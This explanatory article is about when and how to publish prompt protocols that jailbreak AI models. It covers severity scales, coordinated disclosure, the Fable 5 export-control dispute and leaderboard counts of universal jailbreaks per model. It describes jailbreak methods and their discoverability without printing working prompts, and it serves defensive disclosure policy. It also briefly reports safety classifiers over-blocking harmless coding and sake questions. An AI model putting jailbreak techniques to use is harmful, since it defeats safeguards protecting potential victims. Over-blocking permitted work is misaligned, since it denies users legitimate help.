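# Publishing AI prompt methods that could be misused: what to withhold, whom to tell first, and how outsiders can check

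## What a prompt protocol is and how publishing one can do harm

Large language models, which run chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, follow instructions written in ordinary language. A company that builds a product on a model writes standing instructions for it, the user types requests, and the replies depend on both. A prompt protocol is a set of instructions for making a model behave in a chosen way, together with the order and settings in which to give them. Most prompt protocols are harmless, and researchers publish them so that others can repeat their work. A few make a model do things that its developer has tried to prevent, and a researcher who writes one must decide how much of it to publish.

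"Prompt protocol" is a descriptive phrase; the field has no settled term. The nearest established one is "evaluation protocol". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which joins nine countries and the European Union, defines it in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as "the full set of operational procedures carried out during an evaluation". This includes the choice of test items, the format of the prompts, and how the tester queries the model and scores the output. The definition covers only tests, whereas a prompt protocol may serve a product, an experiment or an attack. The vocabulary of testing is also still changing. NIST, the US standards institute, described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge" in its January 2026 call for comments, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and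 asked readers which further terms the field should standardise.

### What a protocol contains

To see the parts of a prompt protocol, suppose a researcher wants to know whether a cooking assistant will keep using metric units when the user does not.

| Part | Content in the example |
|---|---|
| System prompt | An instruction to give every quantity in metric units, whatever units the user writes in |
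| User turns | A request for a pancake recipe in cups; a request to double it; a question about pan temperature in Fahrenheit |
| Order | All three in one conversation, with the Fahrenheit question last |
| Settings | A named model version and provider; temperature 0.7; low reasoning effort; 20 separate conversations |
| Scoring rule | A conversation passes if no reply uses cups, ounces or Fahrenheit; the result is the share that pass |

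The system prompt is the standing text that a developer gives the model before the user writes anything. Temperature is a sampling setting that controls how random the model's choice of each word is. Reasoning effort is how much intermediate work the model does before it answers. The order matters because the experiment tests whether the model keeps following an instruction under repeated pressure from the user, and putting the Fahrenheit question first would test something slightly different.

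Small omissions can make such a record useless to the next researcher. The International Network warns that outputs vary even at temperature zero, and that two providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. It therefore advises recording the model version, provider, code version, prompt templates, inference settings and scoring configuration. Testers who have tried to get past a model's safeguards should also document their methods and the observed effects.

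For the pancake protocol, this completeness is good practice. For a protocol that draws out dangerous behaviour, it produces working instructions, and someone who only wants the behaviour needs every row of the table except the scoring rule. Researchers can keep a full record without publishing it. The network itself recommends keeping some test questions private, though for a different reason: a model trained on the questions may score higher than it deserves.

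### Why text is an unusual dual-use artefact

Something is dual-use when it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. The standard example in computing is a tool that finds software flaws, which can help an owner repair them or an attacker break in. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, uses this example in a 2026 post on the safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5. It adds that in the riskier kinds of security work, legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A published prompt includes neither piece of information, and a university researcher receives the same file as someone planning to harm others.

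A published prompt is also easy to misuse. Someone who wants to misuse a dual-use chemical must obtain it, store it and know how to handle it, and each step gives the authorities a chance to notice. A prompt takes a second to copy, and the person who pastes it into a chat window often doesn't need to know why it works. Some ways around a safeguard take skilled prompting and many retries, but a well-kept protocol records that work, so publishing it can spare the next person most of the effort.

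The same text may also work on several models, including other companies' models that the author never tested, but it is hard to predict which ones. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions*, report that the effect of a system prompt varies with phrasing, formatting, conversation length and other safeguards, and may differ even within one family of models. A protocol that fails on one model may therefore work on another, and the only way to find out is to test it.

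If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can sometimes block a known prompt for every user at once.

### Hosted and downloadable models

Whether that remedy exists depends on how the developer has released the model. A hosted model runs on machines that the developer or a partner controls, and people use it through an app or an API, a connection that lets their software send requests. An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can copy and run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the host of a model can roll out a fix to all its users, while the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall existing copies or ensure that users install an update.

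Anthropic's handling of Fable 5 in the summer of 2026 shows how much a host can do. According to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it released the model on 9 June. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. The controls barred foreign nationals, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time. Before access returned on 1 July, the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and replies. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but this figure doesn't measure how well it blocks other techniques. The new classifier also stops harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

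A developer who has released a model's weights can do none of this. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, for two downloadable models from 2025, acknowledges that determined attackers could retrain them to get around refusals, and that OpenAI could then neither add safeguards nor revoke access. Websites that host model files can take them down. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this is a real obstacle to casual misusers, but a motivated person can still find a copy elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats the misuse of open-weight models as a problem that countries share, because the models' spread is international and irreversible.

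How long a risky protocol stays dangerous depends on the type of model it works on. A prompt that works only on a hosted model may stop working once the developer has responded, but one that works on a downloadable model keeps working for as long as anyone keeps the model's files.

Prompts for downloadable models are not always more dangerous to publish than prompts for closed ones. A skilled attacker can remove a downloadable model's safeguards by retraining it, so a prompt that does the same thing adds little. The prompt matters more to the many people who lack that skill. Attackers may also be able to use downloadable models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, so an author who developed a protocol entirely on a downloadable model should not assume that it works only there.

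### Behaviour control, research prompts and jailbreaks

Prompt protocols fall into three kinds, according to what their authors want from them.

Ordinary behaviour control is by far the most common kind and includes the system prompts of commercial assistants. Anthropic began publishing the system prompts of its chat products in August 2024 (Willison 2024). For current models, its *System prompts* page gives only one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off. Anthropic does not publish the versions used in chats with web search.

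The contents are mostly mundane. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) compares the prompts for two successive models and finds new rules against reproducing lyrics and drawing well-known cartoon characters, and an instruction to avoid the word "genuinely". Willison also asked the newer model about a tool for ending abusive conversations. Its answer described detailed rules missing from the published text and attributed them to extra instructions that come with particular features. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, though this one is consistent with Anthropic's statement that other versions exist.

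Publishing prompts of this kind seems to do little harm. Anthropic does not try to stop users from extracting Claude's system prompt, and in its post on Fable 5's safeguards it excludes such techniques from cybersecurity risk. Publishing also lets outsiders follow what changed and when, which has some value after incidents like the one in 2025, when xAI found and reversed an unauthorised change to the system prompt of its assistant, Grok, that had led Grok to make false claims about a "white genocide". Neumann and colleagues, who discuss the case, caution that a system prompt is evidence of what the developer intended but cannot establish what the model will do.

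Some research prompts are meant to elicit bad behaviour, because a scientist who wants to know whether a model would deceive its user, or could help with an attack, has to bring about the behaviour to study it. Testers measuring the upper limit of a model's ability may need to adjust their prompts from run to run so that the model refuses less often, which the International Network describes as a normal part of the work. Someone trying to defeat a safeguard does something very similar. The two differ in their purpose, whether they have permission, and what happens to the output, none of which is visible in the prompt.

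In September 2025 a researcher found that a prompt written for safety research also worked as a universal jailbreak. Good intentions are therefore poor evidence that a protocol is safe to release, and researchers have reason to check what else their prompts can do.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests that are very unlikely to be harmful but that the safeguards block out of caution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests and worries developers most. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but it had written in an earlier statement on access to the model that probably no provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks.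 If that is right, researchers will keep finding jailbreaks, and the question of what to publish will come up again with each new model.

### The parties and the decisions they face

A protocol's author is the person or team that wrote it and wants to publish it. The developer trained the model and, if the model is hosted, can usually change how it responds. The user relies on the model for ordinary purposes and suffers when a safeguard is too weak or too broad. The attacker wants to use the behaviour the protocol produces to do harm. The public includes the people an attack would hurt and other researchers who want to check the author's claim. Because the public cannot check evidence that is withheld, the author may ask a third-party auditor, a person or body outside both the developer and the author, to examine it and report a judgement.

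Most of the terms for dealings between these parties come from computer security and contract law. In coordinated disclosure, often called responsible disclosure, the author tells the affected developer first and publishes at an agreed time or after a deadline. The embargo is the period in which both sides keep the flaw from the public so that the developer can fix it. A developer may ask the author to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that limits what a person may reveal. It may also offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test a system in good faith and within stated rules. Redaction means removing or replacing part of a document before release and telling readers that something is missing. An author who cuts a passage without telling them misleads them about what the paper contains.

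The author must first judge how much harm a release would add to what attackers can already do. If it would add almost none, there is little reason to withhold anything. If it would add a substantial amount, the author must decide whether publication would still help defenders more than attackers, and which parts of the text to redact. The author then decides which developers to tell, how long to wait, and what to sign. Finally, if the prompts are withheld, sceptical readers can't rerun the experiment, so the author must either let an auditor see the withheld material or find a way to demonstrate the result while keeping the prompts private.

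## Judging how much harm a release would add

An author deciding whether a prompt protocol is too dangerous to publish should estimate its marginal risk, which is the harm that people could do after publication but not before. The author should start with what attackers can already do. A protocol may get a model to produce alarming text and still add almost no risk, because anyone can already get the same text from a library or another model.

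Publishing a protocol adds roughly h × (n₁ − n₀) harm. Here h is the extra harm an attacker can do with the protocol compared with using other tools, n₀ is the number of attackers who would get the protocol or something equally good if the author published nothing, and n₁ is the number who would have it after publication. The added harm is zero if the protocol unlocks nothing new or if everyone who would misuse it already has it. Nobody can know these numbers exactly, but the formula shows why publishing a severe jailbreak may add little harm. Publication mostly reaches people who could not have written the protocol themselves, so h should measure the extra harm those people would do with it.

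AI developers have begun to grade jailbreaks on scales that cover many of these factors. They designed the scales to describe flaws and decide which to fix first, so an author deciding what to publish has to adapt them.

### Four things to estimate

Suppose a researcher has a protocol that gets a hosted model to search software for security flaws when it would normally refuse. The researcher can judge the protocol on the four factors Anthropic set out in a draft scale in July 2026.

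Capability gain is how far one successful jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available. In software security, these include scanners that automatically check programs for flaws, public collections of attack code, and other AI models. Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss, but sees a benefit in letting it find those that many models can find. The researcher should therefore give the same task to several other models, without the protocol, and compare the results. Unreliable output reduces the gain. If the jailbroken model lists twenty flaws and only two are real, the attacker needs an expert to pick out the real ones.

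Breadth is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack that the technique works on. A broad technique lets an attacker hit many targets and is more likely to help with every step of a multi-step attack. In Anthropic's draft, a technique that works on a single software flaw scores 0 for breadth. None of the four factors measures how many models the technique works on, so the researcher has to check that separately.

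CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a US policy proposal from a Washington think tank, includes a related factor called depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works for one reply, through a longer conversation, or while the model carries out a long task on its own. A protocol that yields one useful answer before the model starts refusing again is less dangerous than one that lasts for a whole search.

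Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack once they have the recipe. Anthropic distinguishes this from capability gain, which concerns skill at attacking computers rather than skill at handling language models. For example, a protocol might need only copying and pasting, yet produce output that is useful only to experienced attackers.

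Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. It gets the maximum score if the technique is public or so easy to find that it is effectively public. It gets 0 if finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. SecurityBrief UK's summary of the draft describes a middle case, in which professional testers can find the technique with standard effort.

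A technique can get a 0 because it is hard to find or only because it is still secret. Publishing a technique that is hard to find gives attackers something they would otherwise have lacked for a long time. If the technique is secret but easy to find, somebody else will probably find it soon, so publication adds less. The researcher should therefore estimate how long a stranger would take to find the technique, however well the team has kept its own copy secret.

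One way to estimate the harm a release would add is by how much money it would save an attacker. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI launched a ranking of model safeguards. It tested four leading models under identical conditions to find what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Publishing a working prompt would save a competent attacker roughly that amount at most. The figure understates the prompt's value to people who could not have developed a jailbreak even with the money.

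Attackers may be able to find jailbreaks for some models quickly. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* cites research by one of its authors, who found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple, publicly available techniques. Publishing another jailbreak for either of those two models would add little to an attacker's options, but publishing the first one for a well-defended model could add a great deal.

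### Anthropic's draft severity scale

Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale combines the four factors. A grader scores each factor, adds the scores and converts the total into a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it.

The parts of a risk multiply, so a devastating technique that no attacker can obtain does no harm. Anthropic adds the scores, but it describes the scale as logarithmic in spirit. If each point stands for a several-fold increase, adding points works like multiplying the quantities behind them. Logarithms can't represent zero, so Anthropic has a separate rule for jailbreaks that give an attacker nothing. If capability gain is 0, the grader stops, and the finding is CJS-0 however broad, easy or public it is.

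For every other finding, the calculated level is a floor. Graders may raise the level if they think the calculation underestimates the real risk, but they may not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

- a single output is dangerous enough by itself, such as a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable;
- no fix is possible in the near term;
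- the jailbreak combines with other unfixed problems to create a materially worse risk.

Anyone whose protocol works on a downloadable model should give heavy weight to the lack of a fix. Because of the floor, the grader can't correct the calculation when it overestimates a risk, so an author who follows the scale strictly will withhold some work that was safe to publish.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines three cases in which a jailbroken model finds it. The model does essentially the same thing in each case, but the tools available to everyone else depend on the date. Two cases are set in December 2021 and rank as more severe, because Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found the flaw then. The third is set today, when every scanner detects Log4Shell,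 so capability gain is 0 and the finding is rated CJS-0.

An author who uses this reasoning must measure a protocol's capability gain against the tools that were public at a fixed date before its publication. Once the protocol is online, attackers have it too, so a grader who compared it with everything public would find no gain and would count every published jailbreak as harmless.

### The Frontier Model Forum's ratings

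The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. Like Anthropic's draft, it covers jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards. Kumari's *Explained* lists its four factors as capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. These correspond closely to Anthropic's, with some differences in wording. For instance, capability scope covers both how powerful and how broad the unlocked capability is.

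Each factor gets a rating from 0 to 3 (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*). The Forum groups the ratings under severity and likelihood. Capability gain and scope describe what an attacker gets, so they bear on severity, while the two ease ratings bear on likelihood. As in Anthropic's draft, the baseline for capability gain moves as other tools improve. The Forum describes version 1.0 as an initial release that it will test against different jailbreaks, and it invited comments until 21 December 2026.

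Separate ratings show an author which part of the risk publication changes. Suppose the researcher with the flaw-finding protocol has told nobody outside the team about it, rates it 2 on every factor except discovery, and is now considering posting the full prompts.

| Factor | Prompts confidential | Prompts public |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 2 | 2 |
| Capability scope | 2 | 2 |
| Ease of deployment | 2 | 2 |
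| Ease of discovery | 0 | 3 |

This invented case assumes that the Forum rates discovery as Anthropic does, lowest for a confidential technique and highest for a public one. On that assumption, publication doesn't change the jailbreak's severity but makes it much more likely that someone will use it. The author is responsible for this difference between the columns, which a single grade for the jailbreak would not show.

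Publication can affect the other ratings a little. If the researcher also posts a program that runs the protocol automatically, deployment becomes easier and its rating may rise from 2 to 3. Discovery may not reach 3 if the researcher describes the general technique but leaves out the prompts. CNAS makes this distinction in a factor it calls diffusion, which ranks an openly published prompt above an openly published technique. How long the higher rating lasts depends on how long the technique keeps working once the developer knows about it.

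### A score that publication does not change

0DIN, which takes reports of jailbreaks from outside researchers, uses a different kind of score. Its Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF) rates each technique from 0 to 10. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* says the framework was inspired by the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard scale for flaws in ordinary software, which gave security researchers shared terms for deciding what to fix first.

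The JEF score has four inputs, each between 0 and 1:

JEF = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV is the share of tested companies whose models the technique jailbreaks, and BM is the share of tested models it jailbreaks. RT is the share of subjects an attacker can redirect the technique to. FD, for fidelity, measures how much of the prohibited content the model produces. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives the example of a technique that affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects and has an average fidelity of 80%. Its score is 10 × (0.15 + 0.105 + 0.2 + 0.24), or 6.95.

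None of the inputs to the JEF score depends on who knows about the technique, so it scores 6.95 whether it is secret or widely known. Publication could even lower the score if developers respond by blocking the technique, because fewer companies and models would then be affected. JEF compares techniques with one another and includes the number of models at risk, which Anthropic's factors leave out, but it doesn't measure how much harm publication would add.

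It also doesn't measure capability gain. A technique would score a perfect 10 if it made every tested model give complete prohibited answers on every subject, even if anyone could find the same material in a library. The same technique would be CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale.

When 0DIN scores techniques on illegal drugs and copyright, it leaves out Grok, Mistral's models and Cohere's Command R because they are so permissive on certain topics that they would distort the results. That is reasonable for testing how well a technique defeats safeguards, but an assessment of marginal risk should start with the permissive models. If one of them answers a request without a jailbreak, attackers gain very little from a jailbreak that makes a stricter model answer it.

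### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

A jailbreak of disputed severity led to the export controls that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026. According to CNAS, officials had heard that researchers at several companies besides Amazon had jailbroken the model and had apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks. The Commerce Department imposed the controls, the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model, when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access.

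Anthropic and the administration described the flaw very differently. CNAS quotes Anthropic as calling it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and saying there was only "verbal evidence" for it. The administration stressed that the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". Outside writers have also been cautious, and AI Frontiers refers to an "alleged narrow cyber jailbreak".

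These statements are compatible. Anthropic's word "narrow" is a claim about breadth, while the administration's phrase is about how far to believe the report, not how severe the finding was. Neither addresses capability gain, which would have decided the grade on Anthropic's own scale. The finding would have been CJS-0 if other widely available models could have supplied the same information. If only Fable 5 could have supplied it, the grade might have been high even for a narrow technique, because graders may raise the level for one sufficiently dangerous output.

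The evidence on discoverability was mixed. The report was confidential, which suggests a low score. But officials heard that several companies had jailbroken the model within days. If so, attackers might not have needed a published method. CNAS adds that Fable 5's documentation recorded a jailbreak by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute developed it for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. The existence of a jailbreak was therefore unsurprising, and a proportionate response depended on how serious this one was.

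When CNAS published its account on 26 June, the model was still offline and it was unclear how dangerous the technique was. Anthropic later restored access with a new classifier, but the classifier's success rate shows only how well the fix works, not how dangerous the technique had been or whether the suspension was justified.

Anthropic argues that developers and governments need a shared scale so that they can discuss the risk of each jailbreak in consistent terms. The June dispute supports that argument, since each side stressed something that the other did not deny. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the proposal as a sign that AI companies have reached a conclusion that people who manage software flaws reached years ago. It reports that Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, so the company whose researchers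 found the Fable 5 flaw is helping to write the rules for grading future flaws. A shared scale also helps authors, because a researcher who is told that a paper is "too dangerous" can ask which factor the developer rates highly, and against which tools.

Even with a scale, settling the June dispute would have required someone to run the technique, compare its output with that of other models and show both sides the results.

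### Who grades, and against what

Anthropic's draft does not assign the grading to anyone outside the developer, and Anthropic itself reviews reports of Fable 5 jailbreaks. Developers are well placed to grade harm because they know the model and can see how people use it. They also have a stake in the result, since a low grade helps them keep a product on sale and a high one helps them persuade an author to hold back an embarrassing paper.

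Authors aren't neutral about how their findings are graded either. A high grade makes a finding look important and can determine whether it is accepted, since 0DIN takes only techniques that score above set thresholds, but a low grade makes the finding easier to publish.

CNAS would give the job to the US government. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the government, and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, test it on models from across the industry and assess the risk. They would also authorise public disclosure. Companies would then no longer grade jailbreaks of their own models. But the government was a party to the dispute in June, and a researcher might reasonably hesitate to let a security agency decide when a paper can appear. Until there is a body that all sides trust, the author and the developer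 can grade the protocol separately and compare their ratings factor by factor, which will show where they disagree even if it doesn't resolve the disagreement.

Anthropic's scale and the Forum's framework are also limited because they cover only cybersecurity, so authors who work on other dangers have to find their own comparisons. Someone whose protocol draws out biological information can still ask the four questions, but should compare the output with textbooks, published papers and other models, and should also ask how much laboratory skill a reader would need. JEF covers more subjects. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) lists illicit drugs, chemical and biological threats, genetic manipulation and copyright violations. These harms differ so much that a fidelity score of 80 means something very different for a copyrighted text than for a chemical weapon.

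In cybersecurity, the same jailbreak can do very different amounts of damage depending on what the model is connected to. Kumari reports Microsoft's view that people should judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, rather than by the technique alone. A jailbreak that gets a forbidden paragraph out of a chat assistant might lead to theft if used on a model with access to a company's customer records. Researchers cannot know every system where readers will try their prompts, so it makes sense to grade the harm by what the prompts could do in the most exposed kind of system in common use.

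Grades also go out of date. Severity fell in the Log4Shell cases as defenders' tools improved, but it can also rise. A protocol that elicits only modest help from today's models may elicit expert help from next year's, if it still works on them, and by then the author can't take the text back.

How easily outsiders could find a technique can change just as quickly. CNAS reports that by January 2026, testers had found no universal jailbreak for one of Anthropic's defences after more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. In February the UK AI Security Institute developed a stronger way of finding jailbreaks, and in April it found a universal one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. These were different companies' systems, so the figures are not a clean before-and-after comparison, but they are still a reason to distrust older claims that a technique would take outsiders months to find.

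The scores are less exact than they look. In 0DIN's example, if the technique had worked on one more model from one more company, the score would have risen from 6.95 to 7.60, so the second decimal place is not meaningful. 0DIN also chose to weight companies more heavily than models, and another organisation could reasonably do the reverse. Anthropic avoids decimals, but it describes each level only as "several times more serious" than the one below. CJS-4 would be 27 times as serious as CJS-1 if that factor is three, and 125 times as serious if it is five.

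The reasons behind a rating are more useful than the rating itself. An author who gives a protocol a 2 for capability gain should record which tools and models were compared, when they were compared, and who judged the output. A developer who disagrees can then repeat the comparison.

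## Whether publication helps defenders more than attackers

A protocol that would add some harm may still be worth publishing, because the people who protect models read research too. The author has to compare how much publishing it would help someone misuse a model with how much it would help others prevent that misuse.

### Information hazards and the offence-defence balance

*Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A full working prompt is the same type of hazard, though usually a far milder one. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, or just the news that something is possible, because a skilled reader may be able to work out the rest. An attention hazard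 comes from pointing at information that is already public. Attackers have countless options, and a warning about the most powerful one shortens their search.

Secrecy also carries a risk. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

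Bostrom sets aside the question of how these harms compare with the benefits of knowledge. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) take up part of it in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. In international relations, the offence-defence balance is how easy attacking is compared with defending. Shevlane and Dafoe apply the term to knowledge and ask which side a publication helps more. Attackers gain if they can use the knowledge and would not have obtained it otherwise. Those who gain most are skilled enough to apply the research but not to make the discovery themselves. Defenders gain if they did not already know about the problem, if publication brings in more people to work on it, if an effective solution exists, and if they can spread the solution easily.

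Publishing a prompt protocol helps a wider range of people, because even those with very little skill can copy it. If the protocol took months of specialist work to develop, publication also helps skilled people.

A rough calculation shows how these conditions combine. Suppose people misuse a protocol m₀ times a week if the author only reports it privately, and m₁ times a week if the author publishes it. The developer takes t₀ weeks to fix the flaw after a private report and t₁ weeks after publication. Publication reduces total misuse only if

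m₁ × t₁ < m₀ × t₀

Publication reduces total misuse only if it speeds up the repair by a larger factor than it increases the weekly rate of misuse. Suppose a private report leads to a fix in eight weeks, with one misuse a week, for a total of 8. If publication cuts the repair time to two weeks but raises misuse to ten a week, the total is 20, so publication does more harm. This calculation leaves out the ordinary benefits of open science, as does Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, which they describe as only one input to a decision about publishing.

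### GPT-2 and the comparison with software flaws

AI researchers argued publicly about this in 2019. That February, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but held back the weights of its larger versions because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake product reviews, comments and news. OpenAI released the model in stages and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from computer security.

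OpenAI's critics also drew on computer security. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first objected that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published a similar model in full, he accepted that there were dangers but argued that researchers needed access to the tools to guard against them. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that an attacker could easily do the same. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, complained that OpenAI's delay lasted several months, while researchers who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, so that people could study the threat. The team published the code at once, but researchers had to email for the larger model's weights until the team released those too some months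 later.

The students showed that withholding the weights would not stop a capable team. Withholding them could still be useful, because most people who might want a fake-news generator could not have built one. Shevlane and Dafoe make a similar point about government propaganda, since governments may well employ people who could do the research themselves. They advise authors to consider all potential wrongdoers, not only the most capable.

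Shevlane and Dafoe also doubt that lessons from software carry over to AI. A software company can often write a patch within weeks, send it out automatically and remove the flaw completely. Fake text exploits people's habit of trusting what they read, which can't be patched. They compare this problem to a flaw in master-key locks that a researcher published in 2003, which could be fully fixed only by replacing the locks. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

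They wrote before ChatGPT existed. Jailbreaks of hosted models fit the software comparison better than GPT-2 did, because the developer can patch them for everyone. Jailbreaks of downloadable models are closer to the master-key problem.

### The argument for openness

A frequent argument for publication, that attackers will find the method anyway, is right about a jailbreak that takes minutes to find but much less so about one that took months. Methods do spread without researchers' help. For example, AI Frontiers cites a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. But a prompt that works without training would still help such a group.

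Shevlane and Dafoe add that an author estimating how many attackers would get the method anyway should count those who would discover it themselves, but not those who would get it only from another researcher's paper. Authors should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" An author can fairly object that withholding protects nobody if a rival's paper is coming anyway, but if every author reasons this way, a method that all of them could have kept private becomes public.

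Another argument for openness is that defenders can fix only what they know about. According to AI Frontiers, companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but they can be told privately. In *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute describes how his team found attacks on OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, reported them and worked with the companies on fixes. The argument therefore supports telling developers, but it supports publishing only if the author cannot reach some defenders privately, such as small companies that build products on a vulnerable model, or academics who might design a better general defence.

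Other researchers need to replicate the claim, which usually requires the exact prompt and settings. But a few competent sceptics can do this without the prompt being made public. If the prompt for a hosted model is published before the developer fixes the flaw, readers can repeat the experiment, but attackers can use the prompt too. Publishing after the fix is much safer, but readers who try the prompt will see it fail and won't know whether it ever worked.

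Public pressure may make a slow developer act. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, complains in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that one developer will dismiss a serious jailbreak as "not on our roadmap" while another treats the same kind of output as a top priority. In AI Frontiers, Gleave and his co-author credit outside pressure for Anthropic's open channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks, set up after the government's action over Fable 5. Anthropic's programme for chemical and biological jailbreaks is still much more restrictive. This suggests that pressure works, but here it came from a government acting on a confidential report. An author may be able to pressure a developer by publishing the result and keeping the prompt private.

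### The argument for withholding

Attackers can use a published prompt immediately, while the developer still has to reproduce the flaw, build a fix and check that the fix doesn't block too many harmless requests. AI Frontiers warns that attackers could use this delay to collect dangerous information from every affected model. The developer can later block the prompt but cannot take back the answers people have saved. This is a strong reason to delay publication until a fix works on every affected model, but a poor reason to keep the prompt secret after that.

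Some weaknesses may never be fully fixed, because many different prompts can exploit the same one. A developer who blocks a published prompt's exact wording may leave the underlying weakness in place, and readers can use the prompt to find similar ones. Google has said it doesn't consider disclosure programmes the right solution for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". AI Frontiers disputes this, arguing that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples.

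Experts also differ on how well such defences can work. Gleave believed for much of a decade that attackers would keep the advantage. He now thinks that, with the right technology, defenders have the advantage in stopping language models from giving long, detailed help with harmful requests. Davies was more cautious in December 2025. In his team's experience, attackers had responded to each improvement in safeguards with more sophisticated methods, and he thought the field was far from solving the problem against dedicated attackers.

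Blocking a whole class can also inconvenience ordinary users. When Gleave asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the system treated it as a biology question and passed him to a less capable model. Developers may accept such mistakes in biology, but Gleave thinks they cannot in cybersecurity, because malicious code may closely resemble legitimate code and programming brings in much of their revenue. An author with a cybersecurity protocol should therefore be slower to assume that the developer can fix the whole class.

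Another reason to hold back is that other developers may not know about the flaw. If an author tells one company, waits for its fix and then publishes a prompt that also works on a rival's model, the rival's users become less safe on the day the paper appears. Authors therefore have reason to test several models and warn every affected company before publication. Silence doesn't protect the rival's users either, because the rival cannot fix a flaw that nobody has reported to it. AI Frontiers criticizes some non-disclosure agreements on these grounds, since they may prevent an author from telling a second company.

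Skilled attackers hardly need published prompts to break downloadable models. Gleave says that FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to break one. This weakens what seems to be the clearest case for secrecy, that a published prompt may work on a downloadable model indefinitely. Publication can also help developers design their next model. One promising approach is to remove harmful material from the training data, so that a jailbreak has less to draw out.

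### Two sets of tests

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports FAR.AI's July 2026 tests of methods that were mostly public already. The researchers collected 67 techniques from research papers, code repositories and online forums, adapted most of them and added a few of their own. They combined the techniques into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 at random and 500 with an expert's guidance, and tried them on four models. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five subject areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

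| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

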